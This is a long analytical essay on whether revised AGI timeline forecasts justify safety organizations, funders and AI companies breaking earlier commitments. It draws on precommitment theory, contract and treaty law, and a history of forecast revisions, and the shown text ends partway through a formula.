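# When a revised timeline forecast justifies breaking earlier institutional commitments

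## What safety organizations commit to, and how forecasts enter

AI safety organizations try to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and they announce many of their plans in advance. They publish research agendas, promise multi-year grants, and adopt policies for when AI systems become more dangerous. Much of this depends on how soon they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can do. These forecasts change, sometimes by years within a few months, and an organization must then decide whether to keep to what it announced.

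In November 2026, many organizations had to decide at the same time whether a new forecast justified breaking earlier commitments. A research group might be halfway through a four-year program, for example, or a funder might have promised a grantee three years of salaries. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was running at about twice its historical pace. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and now thought that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. Three days later, Jurkovic (2026) argued in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that most nontechnical people in AI safety should probably switch to work that could produce results within six to twelve months.

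Safety organizations here include research nonprofits, funders, evaluators (which test AI systems or check companies' claims about them) and AI companies that publish safety policies. AI companies are included, even though they build the technology, because outsiders rely on what they promise to do about its dangers. A nonprofit announces an agenda and hires people to carry it out, while a funder promises money. An evaluator's commitments are often in its terms of access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

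### Timeline forecasts and medians

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. Forecasters often report only the median, the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. It is easy to remember and compare, but it leaves out most of what a planner needs.

*Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, published by Forethought, examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of early dates. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, his median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January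 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still.

Suppose a nonprofit runs a two-year training program that finishes in January 2029. A director who has heard only the median forecast of 2030 will conclude that the program ends with about a year to spare. On Kokotajlo's full forecast, there is a 28% chance that the forecast event happens before the program ends. Another forecaster with the same median might put that chance at only 5%, in which case the risk to the program would be more than five times as high on Kokotajlo's forecast.

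The same problem affects revisions, which are changes between two successive forecasts of the same milestone by the same source. Probability can move into the early or distant years without changing the median. When the AI Futures Project released its *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo accepted the median the model gave with his own settings, but spread the probability more widely on both sides, with a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. An organization that tracks only medians would have seen no difference between the model's forecast and his.

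Forecasts also depend on assumptions that people tend to leave out when they repeat the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. Allowing for one can move a date by a year or more. In the earlier post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2024) expected AGI by the end of 2027 and superintelligence soon after, but told a commenter that the median for superintelligence was around mid-2029, largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. Groups that campaign for a pause have a particular reason to check for this assumption, since their success would make it false.

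### AGI and the milestones that stand in for it

People who give dates for AGI are often predicting different events. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Jurkovic's 2024 post sets the threshold at AI that can perform 95% of the remote labor that existed in 2022. Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

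The AI Futures Project has largely given up the term for this reason and forecasts narrower milestones instead. Three of them recur throughout the debate:

- **Automated Coder (AC)** is AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** is AI for which a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. Besides coding, it needs what forecasters call research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
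- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, in AI research and outside it.

People disagree about how much time will separate these milestones. The AI Futures Project's simulations range from a takeoff of a few months after SAR to one that stalls until more computing power is available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly, because a company with SAR can use it to build TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. Someone who already expected AI to stall for lack of data in other fields therefore learns nothing from them about TED-AI.

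So a revised SAR forecast can matter a great deal to one organization and little to another. A group that does technical research for human staff at AI companies may lose its audience when SAR arrives. A group preparing policy for mass unemployment among office workers is planning for something closer to TED-AI. Mowshowitz adds the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That date may matter more than the arrival of SAR or TED-AI, and it need not coincide with any capability milestone.

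### Plans, pledges and if-then commitments

"Commitment" is the general word for anything an organization has announced and would lose something by dropping. Commitments differ in what other people are meant to count on.

A plan is a stated intention that an organization may change without wronging anyone. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an in-house method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to match all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined, and Anthropic met the goal on October 6, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic describes such targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

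A pledge is a public statement about what an organization will do, made so that others will rely on it. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic pledged to publish a report on those risks every three to six months. An outside reviewer who assigns staff to read these reports has grounds for complaint if Anthropic stops publishing them.

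An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure once a specified condition holds, such as an AI system reaching a certain capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, gives the example of Anthropic's commitment to pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap once AI automates enough of the company's research to pass a threshold.

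Real documents mix these types, sometimes within one sentence. In GovAI's example, the "if" is a threshold and the "then" leads to goals that Anthropic has said it may miss, so Anthropic is promising only to try to meet them. Failing to carry out a plan can also have consequences, and Anthropic accepts that falling short of its roadmap would "reflect poorly" on it. Anyone judging a reversal has to read the specific clause, because a title such as "policy" or "roadmap" doesn't show what the organization promised.

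### Three ways a forecast enters a commitment

Forecasts most often enter commitments as unstated assumptions. Ord lists founding a research field, completing a PhD, writing a book and training promising students as work that produces its benefit only after a number of years. An organization that commits to any of these assumes that the years will be available. This assumption is easy to miss when nobody has written it down. Jurkovic addressed such cases in 2024, advising that people who had made plans expecting AGI in 10 or 20 years should probably change or accelerate them. One can find the assumption by asking when the work is due to produce its benefit and what must still be true of the world then.

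Sometimes an organization gives a forecast as the reason for its commitments. Anthropic opens its safety roadmap with the belief that AI capabilities "will improve rapidly in the coming years", and says it must therefore improve its security, its safeguards and its work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Readers can see from this what the goals depend on, but not how far the forecast would have to move before the goals should change, or how they should change. If progress turned out faster than expected, Anthropic could cite the same sentence to justify bringing a target date forward or dropping a slow project in favor of a quick one.

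In the third case, the forecast itself is the trigger. OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which is equivalent to a median forecast of less than two years. Revising the median for such a project from 30 months to 20 would therefore meet the condition, even if nothing had changed in the project itself. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and did not say whose forecast would count. It has since published new principles that omit the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

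A forecast can also trigger a commitment that appears to depend on observation. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI's help with research doubles the pace of capability progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on November 10, 2026, the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document dated the day before had said that the company's newest model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

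People can also disagree about whether a trigger based on observation has been met. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That kind of dispute is still about existing evidence. When the trigger is a forecast, the parties may have to argue about a forecasting model's assumptions or a forecaster's judgment, and the answer can change again next quarter.

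### When the date moves later

Forecasts also lengthen. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, and attributed the change more to better modeling than to new evidence. Individual forecasters have moved their estimates in both directions within two years. Jurkovic's median for AGI was the end of 2027 in the 2024 post. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved it to the end of 2029, explaining that the predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish, and in November, after the METR report, moved it back to around the end of 2027.

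When a forecast moves later, commitments that people made in a hurry become harder to justify. Suppose a funder promised to spend its whole endowment by 2028 because it expected AGI by then. If the forecast moves to 2035, the reason for the promise weakens, but grantees may have hired staff because of it. On similar grounds, Valentine (2025) proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that the wider community pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Mowshowitz, writing during the November 2026 revisions, warned equally against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

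Whichever way the date has moved, the person deciding, or judging someone else's decision, has the same questions to answer. They are best taken in this order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. What was the commitment for, and who has relied on it?
2. Has the forecast really changed, for the same milestone and under the same conditions, and is the change likely to last?
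3. Does the value of the plan depend on the arrival date, and if so, on which part of the distribution?
4. Is the gain from changing course larger than the cost of breaking the commitment, counting wasted work, harm to those who relied on it, and lost credibility?
5. What happened when other organizations reversed themselves in similar circumstances?
6. If the commitment should go, how can the organization withdraw from it properly, and what should it write in its place?

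## What a commitment is for, and who relies on it

Organizations bind themselves in advance mainly to make it harder to give in to a temptation they expect later, or to assure someone else of what they will do. Economists and philosophers call both precommitment, meaning any step by which people limit their own later choices. A new forecast matters differently for each purpose, so anyone deciding whether to break a commitment has to find out what it was for.

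### Resisting a later temptation

The standard example of binding oneself is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing but feared their song would lure him into danger. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) recounts, he told his companions to tie him to the mast and to resist if he tried to get free. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story central to the study of self-control in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). For Elster, binding oneself means setting up a causal process in the outside world, so a private decision to sail straight past would not have counted. By the same standard, a company's private resolve to delay a dangerous release would not count unless someone else could hold up the release or penalize the company for going ahead.

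In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) explained why a person might need to bind himself in advance. Someone who makes the best plan he can today and is free to reconsider it later will generally want to depart from it, even if everything turns out as he expected. The exception is a person who discounts the future at a constant rate, so that each extra month of delay reduces the weight of a benefit by the same proportion.

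Suppose an AI company can release a model on a certain day for a benefit of 10, or test it for another month and get a benefit of 15. With *k* at 0.9 a month, waiting is worth 13.5 on the day and releasing is worth 10. Waiting is also worth 35% more than releasing when the managers consider the choice a year ahead. Suppose instead that they multiply a benefit *t* months away by 1/(1 + *t*), which falls steeply at first and then flattens. A year ahead, releasing on the day is worth 10/13, or 0.77, and waiting is worth 15/14, or 1.07, so they plan to wait. On the day itself, releasing is worth 10 and waiting is worth 7.5, so they release, even though they have learned nothing new since making the plan.

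Strotz described two ways to deal with this. A planner can precommit, by removing the option or arranging a penalty for taking it, or can give up on the ideal plan and choose the best one they will follow. An evaluator that knows it always drops its research when urgent work comes in might take the second approach and announce a one-year agenda instead of a four-year one. Strotz also asked why people do not precommit more often, and answered that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. That applies with some force to anyone planning around AGI, because its date is so uncertain.

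An organization also differs from Odysseus because its staff and directors change. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster conceded that much of what looks like self-binding in politics is some people binding others. A founding board that fixes an agenda for ten years mostly binds later directors, who can fairly complain that they never agreed to it. But a grantee who relied on the organization's word has no reason to care which director gave it.

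### Assuring other people

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960) showed how people can gain by giving up options. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

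Promises reassure people through the same device. Schelling points out that the legal "right" to be sued helps corporations borrow, because nobody would lend to a company they could not sue. Most safety pledges have no legal force and are backed by the organization's reputation instead. Schelling adds that staking a reputation works only in public, because other people have to see both what the organization promised and what it did.

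Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that even a policymaker with no weakness of will needs to make binding commitments. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. A government that always does what is best in the present situation will protect the houses. People know this, so they build them. If people had known that the government could not build dams or levees, they would not have built the houses.

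A multi-year grant has a similar structure. A funder promises a researcher three years of salary so that she will leave a secure job. Once she has left, the promise has done its work on her, and the funder seems free to ask only what the money would best do now. But if researchers expect funders to ask this every time forecasts move, they will not leave secure jobs. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, a policymaker who chooses afresh in the second period leaves one term out of the calculation:

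(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

Here π₂ is the second-period policy, x₁ and x₂ are what other people do in each period, X₁ and X₂ are the rules they use to choose it, and S is the benefit to society. The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ measures how much people's early decisions depend on what they expect the policymaker to do later. When this factor is zero, the policymaker loses nothing by doing what is best at the time. It is close to zero for a research agenda that nobody outside has acted on, and large for a promise of salary. By the second year, the funder can no longer affect this researcher's decision to leave her job, but it can still affect the next researcher's.

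### Telling news from temptation

A commitment should hold when the organization's preferences change, but it need not always hold when the organization learns something new. Strotz's planner abandons his plan even though his expectations have proved right and his knowledge of the future has not changed. Kydland and Prescott allow for uncertainty by letting each decision depend on what people observe, so the best plan can include different actions for different news. They also suggested making rules slow to change in all but emergencies, and economists have since modeled when such escape clauses are worthwhile.

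Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, draws this line for individuals. For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed partly to defeat desires that people expect to have later. They are weak-willed if they unreasonably revise it because of those desires, but not if they revise it because they have come to believe that its premise was false. This holds even if the belief is unreasonable, as long as it is not a rationalization set off by the desires themselves.

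Other commitments should survive some kinds of news. A farmer who agrees in spring to sell wheat at a fixed price in autumn wants to stop worrying about the price, so a buyer who backed out when the price fell would defeat the purpose of the deal. A promise of three years' salary likewise protects a researcher from the funder's changes of mind, even well-founded ones. Outsiders often can't tell whether an organization changed course because of new evidence or because it wanted to, so they have reason to want a promise that holds in both cases. Schelling makes the related point that a threat is less credible if the other side can see a loophole in it.

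A shorter timeline forecast gives an institution new information, but also a stronger temptation to break its commitments. Suppose an AI company has pledged to test each model for a month before release, and its forecasters then move their median for AGI from 2031 to 2028. They may have good evidence, and the new forecast may bear on what the company should do. But it also makes a month's lead over competitors look more valuable, and it gives managers a respectable argument for cutting the month short, that a company that cares about safety must be at the frontier when AGI arrives. The company made the pledge to resist that kind of pressure. And if models are improving faster than anyone expected, the original reason for testing them has become stronger.

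A research nonprofit halfway through a four-year agenda is usually in a different position. It probably did not adopt the agenda to resist shorter projects, so a director who switches to them after reading the new forecast is not giving in to the temptation the agenda was meant to prevent. The director may be giving in to other temptations, such as following the funders' latest enthusiasm. Some agendas, however, exist to protect slow work from the news cycle. If the nonprofit adopted its agenda for that reason, a striking forecast that makes everything else feel urgent is the kind of pressure its founders meant it to withstand.

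One way to tell whether a new forecast undermines the reason for a commitment or only makes it more burdensome is to ask what the people who wrote the commitment would have done if they had known the forecast, before they had anything to gain from an exception. The people who wrote a testing pledge would hardly have added an exception for AGI being two years away. They would more likely have asked for longer tests, so the forecast has only made the pledge more burdensome. The founders of a ten-year fellowship program might never have started it if told that AGI would probably arrive in year three, so the forecast has undermined their reason for the commitment. A heavier burden can still be a good reason to stop, but the organization should then argue that the burden is too great, not that the commitment's premise has failed.

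### Keeping a commitment that no longer pays

An organization may see correctly that it would do better from now on by breaking a commitment, even though it has learned nothing new and made no mistake. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether keeping the commitment can be rational in such a case.

Much of the argument concerns a thought experiment in *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, you will be paid hours before the time to drink. You do not have to drink to keep the money. Almost anyone would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but by tomorrow afternoon drinking will gain you nothing. Because you know this tonight, Kavka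 argues, you cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. People's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

A company that expects to have every reason to race once AGI is close may therefore be unable to intend, today, to hold back when the time comes. It can publish a safety pledge, but an outsider who understands its incentives will not believe the pledge. Kavka's billionaire forbids outside incentives to drink, but real organizations can arrange such incentives, for example by making the promise to someone who will not release them or by signing away their assets if they break it.

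In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a similar problem that involves a second person. A driver has broken down in the desert at night, and the only passing stranger will rescue him for a large reward, payable when they reach the driver's home. The driver cannot deceive anyone. The stranger will take him home if he would keep his word, but will leave him there if he is purely self-interested, because he would then have no reason to pay once he was safe. This case, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker, resembles institutional pledges more closely than the toxin case does, because the stranger has already rescued the driver when payment is due and loses if the driver does not pay.

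David Gauthier and Edward McClennen conclude that people should be resolute, meaning they should carry out a plan they did well to adopt even when a different act would now serve them better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that being rational means following the way of deliberating that serves one best overall. People who stick to their plans get the million dollars that people who recalculate at every step miss, so Gauthier and McClennen accept that it is rational to drink the toxin.

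Many philosophers find this incredible. Once the money is in the bank, drinking the toxin only makes you ill, and a habit that earned you money yesterday seems to give you no reason to be ill today. J. J. C. Smart had made a similar complaint about "rule-worship" among moralists who follow a useful rule even when breaking it would do more good. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that a rational intention does not make the intended act rational, and that Gauthier's argument to the contrary fails. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes both Gauthier and McClennen. Parfit took a middle position, that it can be rational to make yourself into someone who will later act irrationally. In one of his examples, a man threatened by a robber takes a drug that briefly makes him irrational, because threats are useless against someone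 in that state.

Gauthier later answered the objection in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) by limiting his claim. He argued that one should keep a commitment if keeping it leaves one better off than never having made it. The toxin drinker meets this condition, since getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither. So does an evaluator that won access to a company's models by promising quarterly reports, even in a quarter when the report is hardly worth writing. The nonprofit with the ten-year fellowship program may not. If AGI is likely to arrive before the first fellows finish, the nonprofit might have done better never to have announced the program, and Gauthier's argument then gives it no reason to continue. The fellows may still have a claim on the nonprofit, but that is separate from its own interest.

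Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, defends a more modest kind of steadiness. People make plans because they cannot deliberate about everything when they act, and because they need to coordinate with others. Plans would be of little use for this if people were always reconsidering them. Some news does oblige a person to reconsider, such as learning that the plan has become impossible. Other news only adds to the reasons for the plan and doesn't require a review. Some cases fall in between, such as arriving at a theater and finding that the tickets cost more than expected. For these, Bratman asks whether reconsidering would change the decision, and whether the improvement would be worth the time, the further planning and the damage to other plans that depend on this one. People seldom work this out, and instead rely on habits that are reasonable if they do well enough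 in the long run. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped on reflection.

For a nonprofit, this is a good argument against reopening its agenda at every quarterly forecast, but a weaker one once the board has met to reconsider. Bratman applies it to people who have not stopped to reconsider, partly to avoid Smart's charge of rule-worship. A board that has spent two days on a new forecast and found a clearly better plan can no longer cite the effort of reconsidering as a reason to keep the old one, though it can still cite the money and effort needed to switch.

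Holton expects people to hold more firmly to a resolution they formed to resist a particular temptation. Bales and Handfield (2021) illustrate the difficulty with the Cookie Monster, who may surely keep his resolution not to eat cookies, even though his present desires make keeping it look irrational. But Holton also thinks that persistence can be a fault. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one would be stubborn to go on, because his original reason was trivial and the desire is far stronger than he imagined. A company that pledged to test for catastrophic risks had a serious reason, and it should have expected intense competitive pressure.

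Organizations can ordinarily avoid most of this dispute, because reputation provides the outside incentive that Kavka's billionaire ruled out. Schelling observes that many agreements hold only because each side expects future dealings to be worth more than the gain from cheating now. Short timelines weaken that expectation. Executives who believe AGI will transform the world within a year have less reason to care whether anyone will trust the company in five years. Their incentive to keep a safety pledge may therefore be weakest when the pledge matters most, and outsiders who rely on reputation alone should take that into account.

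### What an organization owes to people who relied on it

Breaking a promise can also wrong someone, whether or not it harms the organization that breaks it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon traces this wrong to expectations. If I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be able to count on it, I must do it unless you release me or I have a special justification. People who count on a promise often act on it, for example by moving to another city, turning down other offers or hiring their own staff. Such reliance cannot fully explain why breaking a promise is wrong, since a promise to a dying friend seems to bind even though the friend will do nothing because of it. But an institution can use reliance to judge who would suffer from a reversal, and roughly how much.

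American contract law also gives weight to reliance. Under section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, a court can enforce a promise even if the promisor received nothing in return. The promisor should reasonably have expected someone to act on the promise, someone must have done so, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. A signed grant letter may well meet this test, but a published research agenda probably would not, and people dispute whether Anthropic's RSP was a promise at all. Even where the law does not apply, it offers a well-developed way to measure how much a broken promise harms the other side.

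Suppose a funder promises a researcher $100,000 a year for three years, and she leaves a job that pays $90,000. After one year the funder reads a new forecast and stops paying. She is out of work for six months and then finds a job at $80,000, so she earns $220,000 over the three years. If the funder had kept its promise, she would have earned $300,000. Lawyers call the $80,000 difference her expectation loss. If the funder had never made the promise, she would have stayed in her old job and earned $270,000, so her reliance loss is $50,000. Courts normally award the expectation loss when someone breaks a contract.

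Some legal economists go on to argue that people should break contracts when the gain is large enough to cover the damages, a doctrine called efficient breach. It has roots in the work of the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that the duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that one must pay damages for not keeping it. Suppose the funder's remaining $200,000 would do $200,000 worth of good with the researcher and $300,000 worth on an urgent project. Moving the money would do $100,000 more good. The funder could pay the researcher her $80,000, leaving her no worse off, and still gain $20,000.

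The argument depends on the funder compensating the researcher. If the funder pays nothing, it gains by switching even to a project that is only $10,000 better, while the researcher loses $80,000. An organization that justifies a reversal by the greater good it can now do, but offers nothing to those it lets down, omits the compensation the doctrine requires. In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), Seana Shiffrin objects to the doctrine even when compensation is paid, because morality requires people to do what they promised, and paying for the failure is not equivalent to doing it.

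Efficient breach also makes little sense for pledges to the public. If legislators shelve a bill on testing AI models because the companies have pledged to test them voluntarily, and the companies drop the pledge two years later, nobody can work out the damages or say who should receive them, and the two years without a law cannot be recovered. An organization can often compensate people when it breaks a commitment on grants, salaries or contracts, but it usually cannot do so for a safety pledge, so it needs a stronger reason to break one.

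### Changed circumstances, and forecasts that everyone knew were uncertain

International law has a rule for states that want to leave a treaty because the world has changed. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can end a treaty or withdraw from it on this ground only if:

- the change is fundamental, and affects circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty;
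- the parties did not foresee it;
- those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent; and
- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that remain.

A state cannot use the rule to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary. It also cannot use the rule if the change resulted from its own breach of the treaty or of another obligation to the other parties. Similarly, an AI company that broke some of its safety pledges to move faster, and so helped to bring AGI closer, would have a weak case for using the shorter timeline to justify dropping the rest.

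The International Court of Justice applies the rule strictly. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in 1992, citing political upheaval, the project's lower profitability and advances in environmental knowledge. In its 1997 judgment in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, the court rejected all of these grounds. It found that the fall in expected profit had not radically transformed what the parties had to do. It also found that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty already had provisions the parties could have used to adjust the project.

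By this standard, a new AGI forecast would seldom release anyone from a commitment. The forecast may make a grant less useful, but the funder still owes the same salary. The standard applies more readily when the task itself has grown. An evaluator might have promised to test every major model before release when companies released three a year. If AI research accelerates, the evaluator might face thirty a year, and it could then say that it never agreed to ten times the work.

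Article 62 also suggests an argument against almost any reversal of this kind. It holds that only unforeseen changes excuse breaking a commitment, and since everyone knows that AGI forecasts are uncertain, a revised forecast can never be an excuse. This argument has some force. A nonprofit that began a two-year program relying on Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast accepted a 28% chance that AI would match top experts before the program ended. If that happens, the nonprofit cannot claim it had no warning. An organization that foresaw the risk could also have written an exception into its promise. If it didn't, those who relied on the promise could reasonably assume there was no exception.

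But this argument would rule out almost every excuse, because people can imagine almost any change in advance. American courts have recognized this problem. In 1956 a shipping company agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran. The Suez Canal closed soon afterwards, so the ship had to go around Africa, and the company wanted more money. In *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966), a federal appeals court accepted that knowing about a risk does not prove that a party agreed to bear it. The company still lost, because the longer voyage was not difficult or expensive enough to excuse it from the contract.

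So it is more useful to ask who was supposed to bear the risk than whether anyone foresaw it. A funder that promises three years of salary takes on the risk that it will later want the money for something else, for example because of a new forecast. A nonprofit that publishes an agenda and says it will review it every year takes on much less risk, because its readers know as well as it does that AGI forecasts change, and can allow for that. Forecast uncertainty therefore counts against organizations that encouraged others to depend on them, but hardly at all against those that only stated their current plans.

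### Questions to put to any commitment

The best evidence of what a commitment was for usually dates from when it was made, such as board minutes, the announcement, or the organization's description of the problem it was solving. It helps to identify the event that the commitment was meant to survive. If the organization wanted to protect slow research from changes of fashion, or safety testing from competition, a forecast that strengthens those pressures is a poor reason to drop the commitment. If it simply thought there was time to finish a project and there no longer is, the commitment no longer serves its purpose.

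Whether an organization can be released from a commitment depends partly on who received it. Schelling notes that the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. If a grantee agrees to end a grant early, the funder has not broken its commitment, so the funder should ask before it decides anything. The public cannot consent in this way. The audience for an internal plan may be only the staff, who can at least have a say in the change.

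The exact wording of a commitment matters. In *We don't torture*, Holton (2017) points out that Presidents Bush and Obama both used those words, Bush to state a fact and Obama to express resolve. "We test every model before release" can be read in the same two ways, and a company that meant only to describe its current practice should have said so. Schelling warns about phrases like "as much as possible" because nobody can check whether the speaker has complied. He also remarks that someone who wants to retreat from a commitment needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the original words that the other side will accept. A reading that nobody proposed until the forecast changed therefore deserves suspicion.

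The organization should list what people did because they believed the commitment, such as leaving jobs, hiring staff, declining offers or deciding not to pass laws. It should ask them directly, since it will not know about all of these actions. It should also identify which of these they can still undo. A researcher who has accepted a fellowship but not yet resigned from her job can recover almost everything if the funder tells her this week that it is withdrawing the fellowship, but much less if it waits until she has moved.

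## How far AGI forecasts have moved

Past revisions to AGI forecasts help readers judge whether a new forecast is unusual. Over the past ten years, forecasts have mostly moved earlier, and in one survey series the date moved 13 years earlier from one year to the next. But forecasts have also moved later, and forecasters have reversed some large revisions within months.

### Surveys of researchers and the Metaculus forecast

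AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2061 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). In 2022 the date was 2060. In 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers answered and the date was 2047.

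AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their forecast was 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, so it moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. The 2023 forecasts for the two questions were 69 years apart, more than five times the 13-year revision.

The forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, moved further. In 2020 its users expected the first general AI system around 2070, and by 2025 they expected it around 2030, about 40 years earlier. They were predicting a single system that could pass a long Turing test, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. Because the last task requires robotics, the forecast is a poor guide for an organization that cares only about when AI will automate AI research.

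### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed record because its members publish forecasts under their own names and explain their revisions. The table lists the team's milestones separately. AC is the automation of coding, SAR is the automation of AI research, and TED-AI is roughly what most people mean by AGI.

| Published | AC | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
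| April 2025 | Lifland's median 2030, for a slightly stronger milestone | – | Most likely year 2027, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median late 2029, Lifland's early 2032 | – | – |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – | Medians about 1.5 years sooner than before |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 | – |
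| November 2026 | – | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took 2027 to be the team's expected date for AGI. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were somewhat later. A year can be the most likely one even when most of the probability falls after it, because that later probability is spread over decades. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's own median for the start of rapid self-improvement slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept the scenario in 2027 partly to avoid the trouble of changing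 it.

The December 2025 model gave later dates mainly because the team had changed its method. The earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland had published 2030 instead to allow for undiscovered mistakes. The model's output therefore moved more than Lifland's own forecast did.

The April revision owed more to new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied mostly on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon AC would require from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change in one person's judgment of what AC requires accounts for a little over six months, perhaps a third of the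 whole revision. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, at four months each.

By August the team had found a method it preferred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the wait until AC is

months to AC = *d* × log₂[(*U*_AC − 1) / (*U*_now − 1)]

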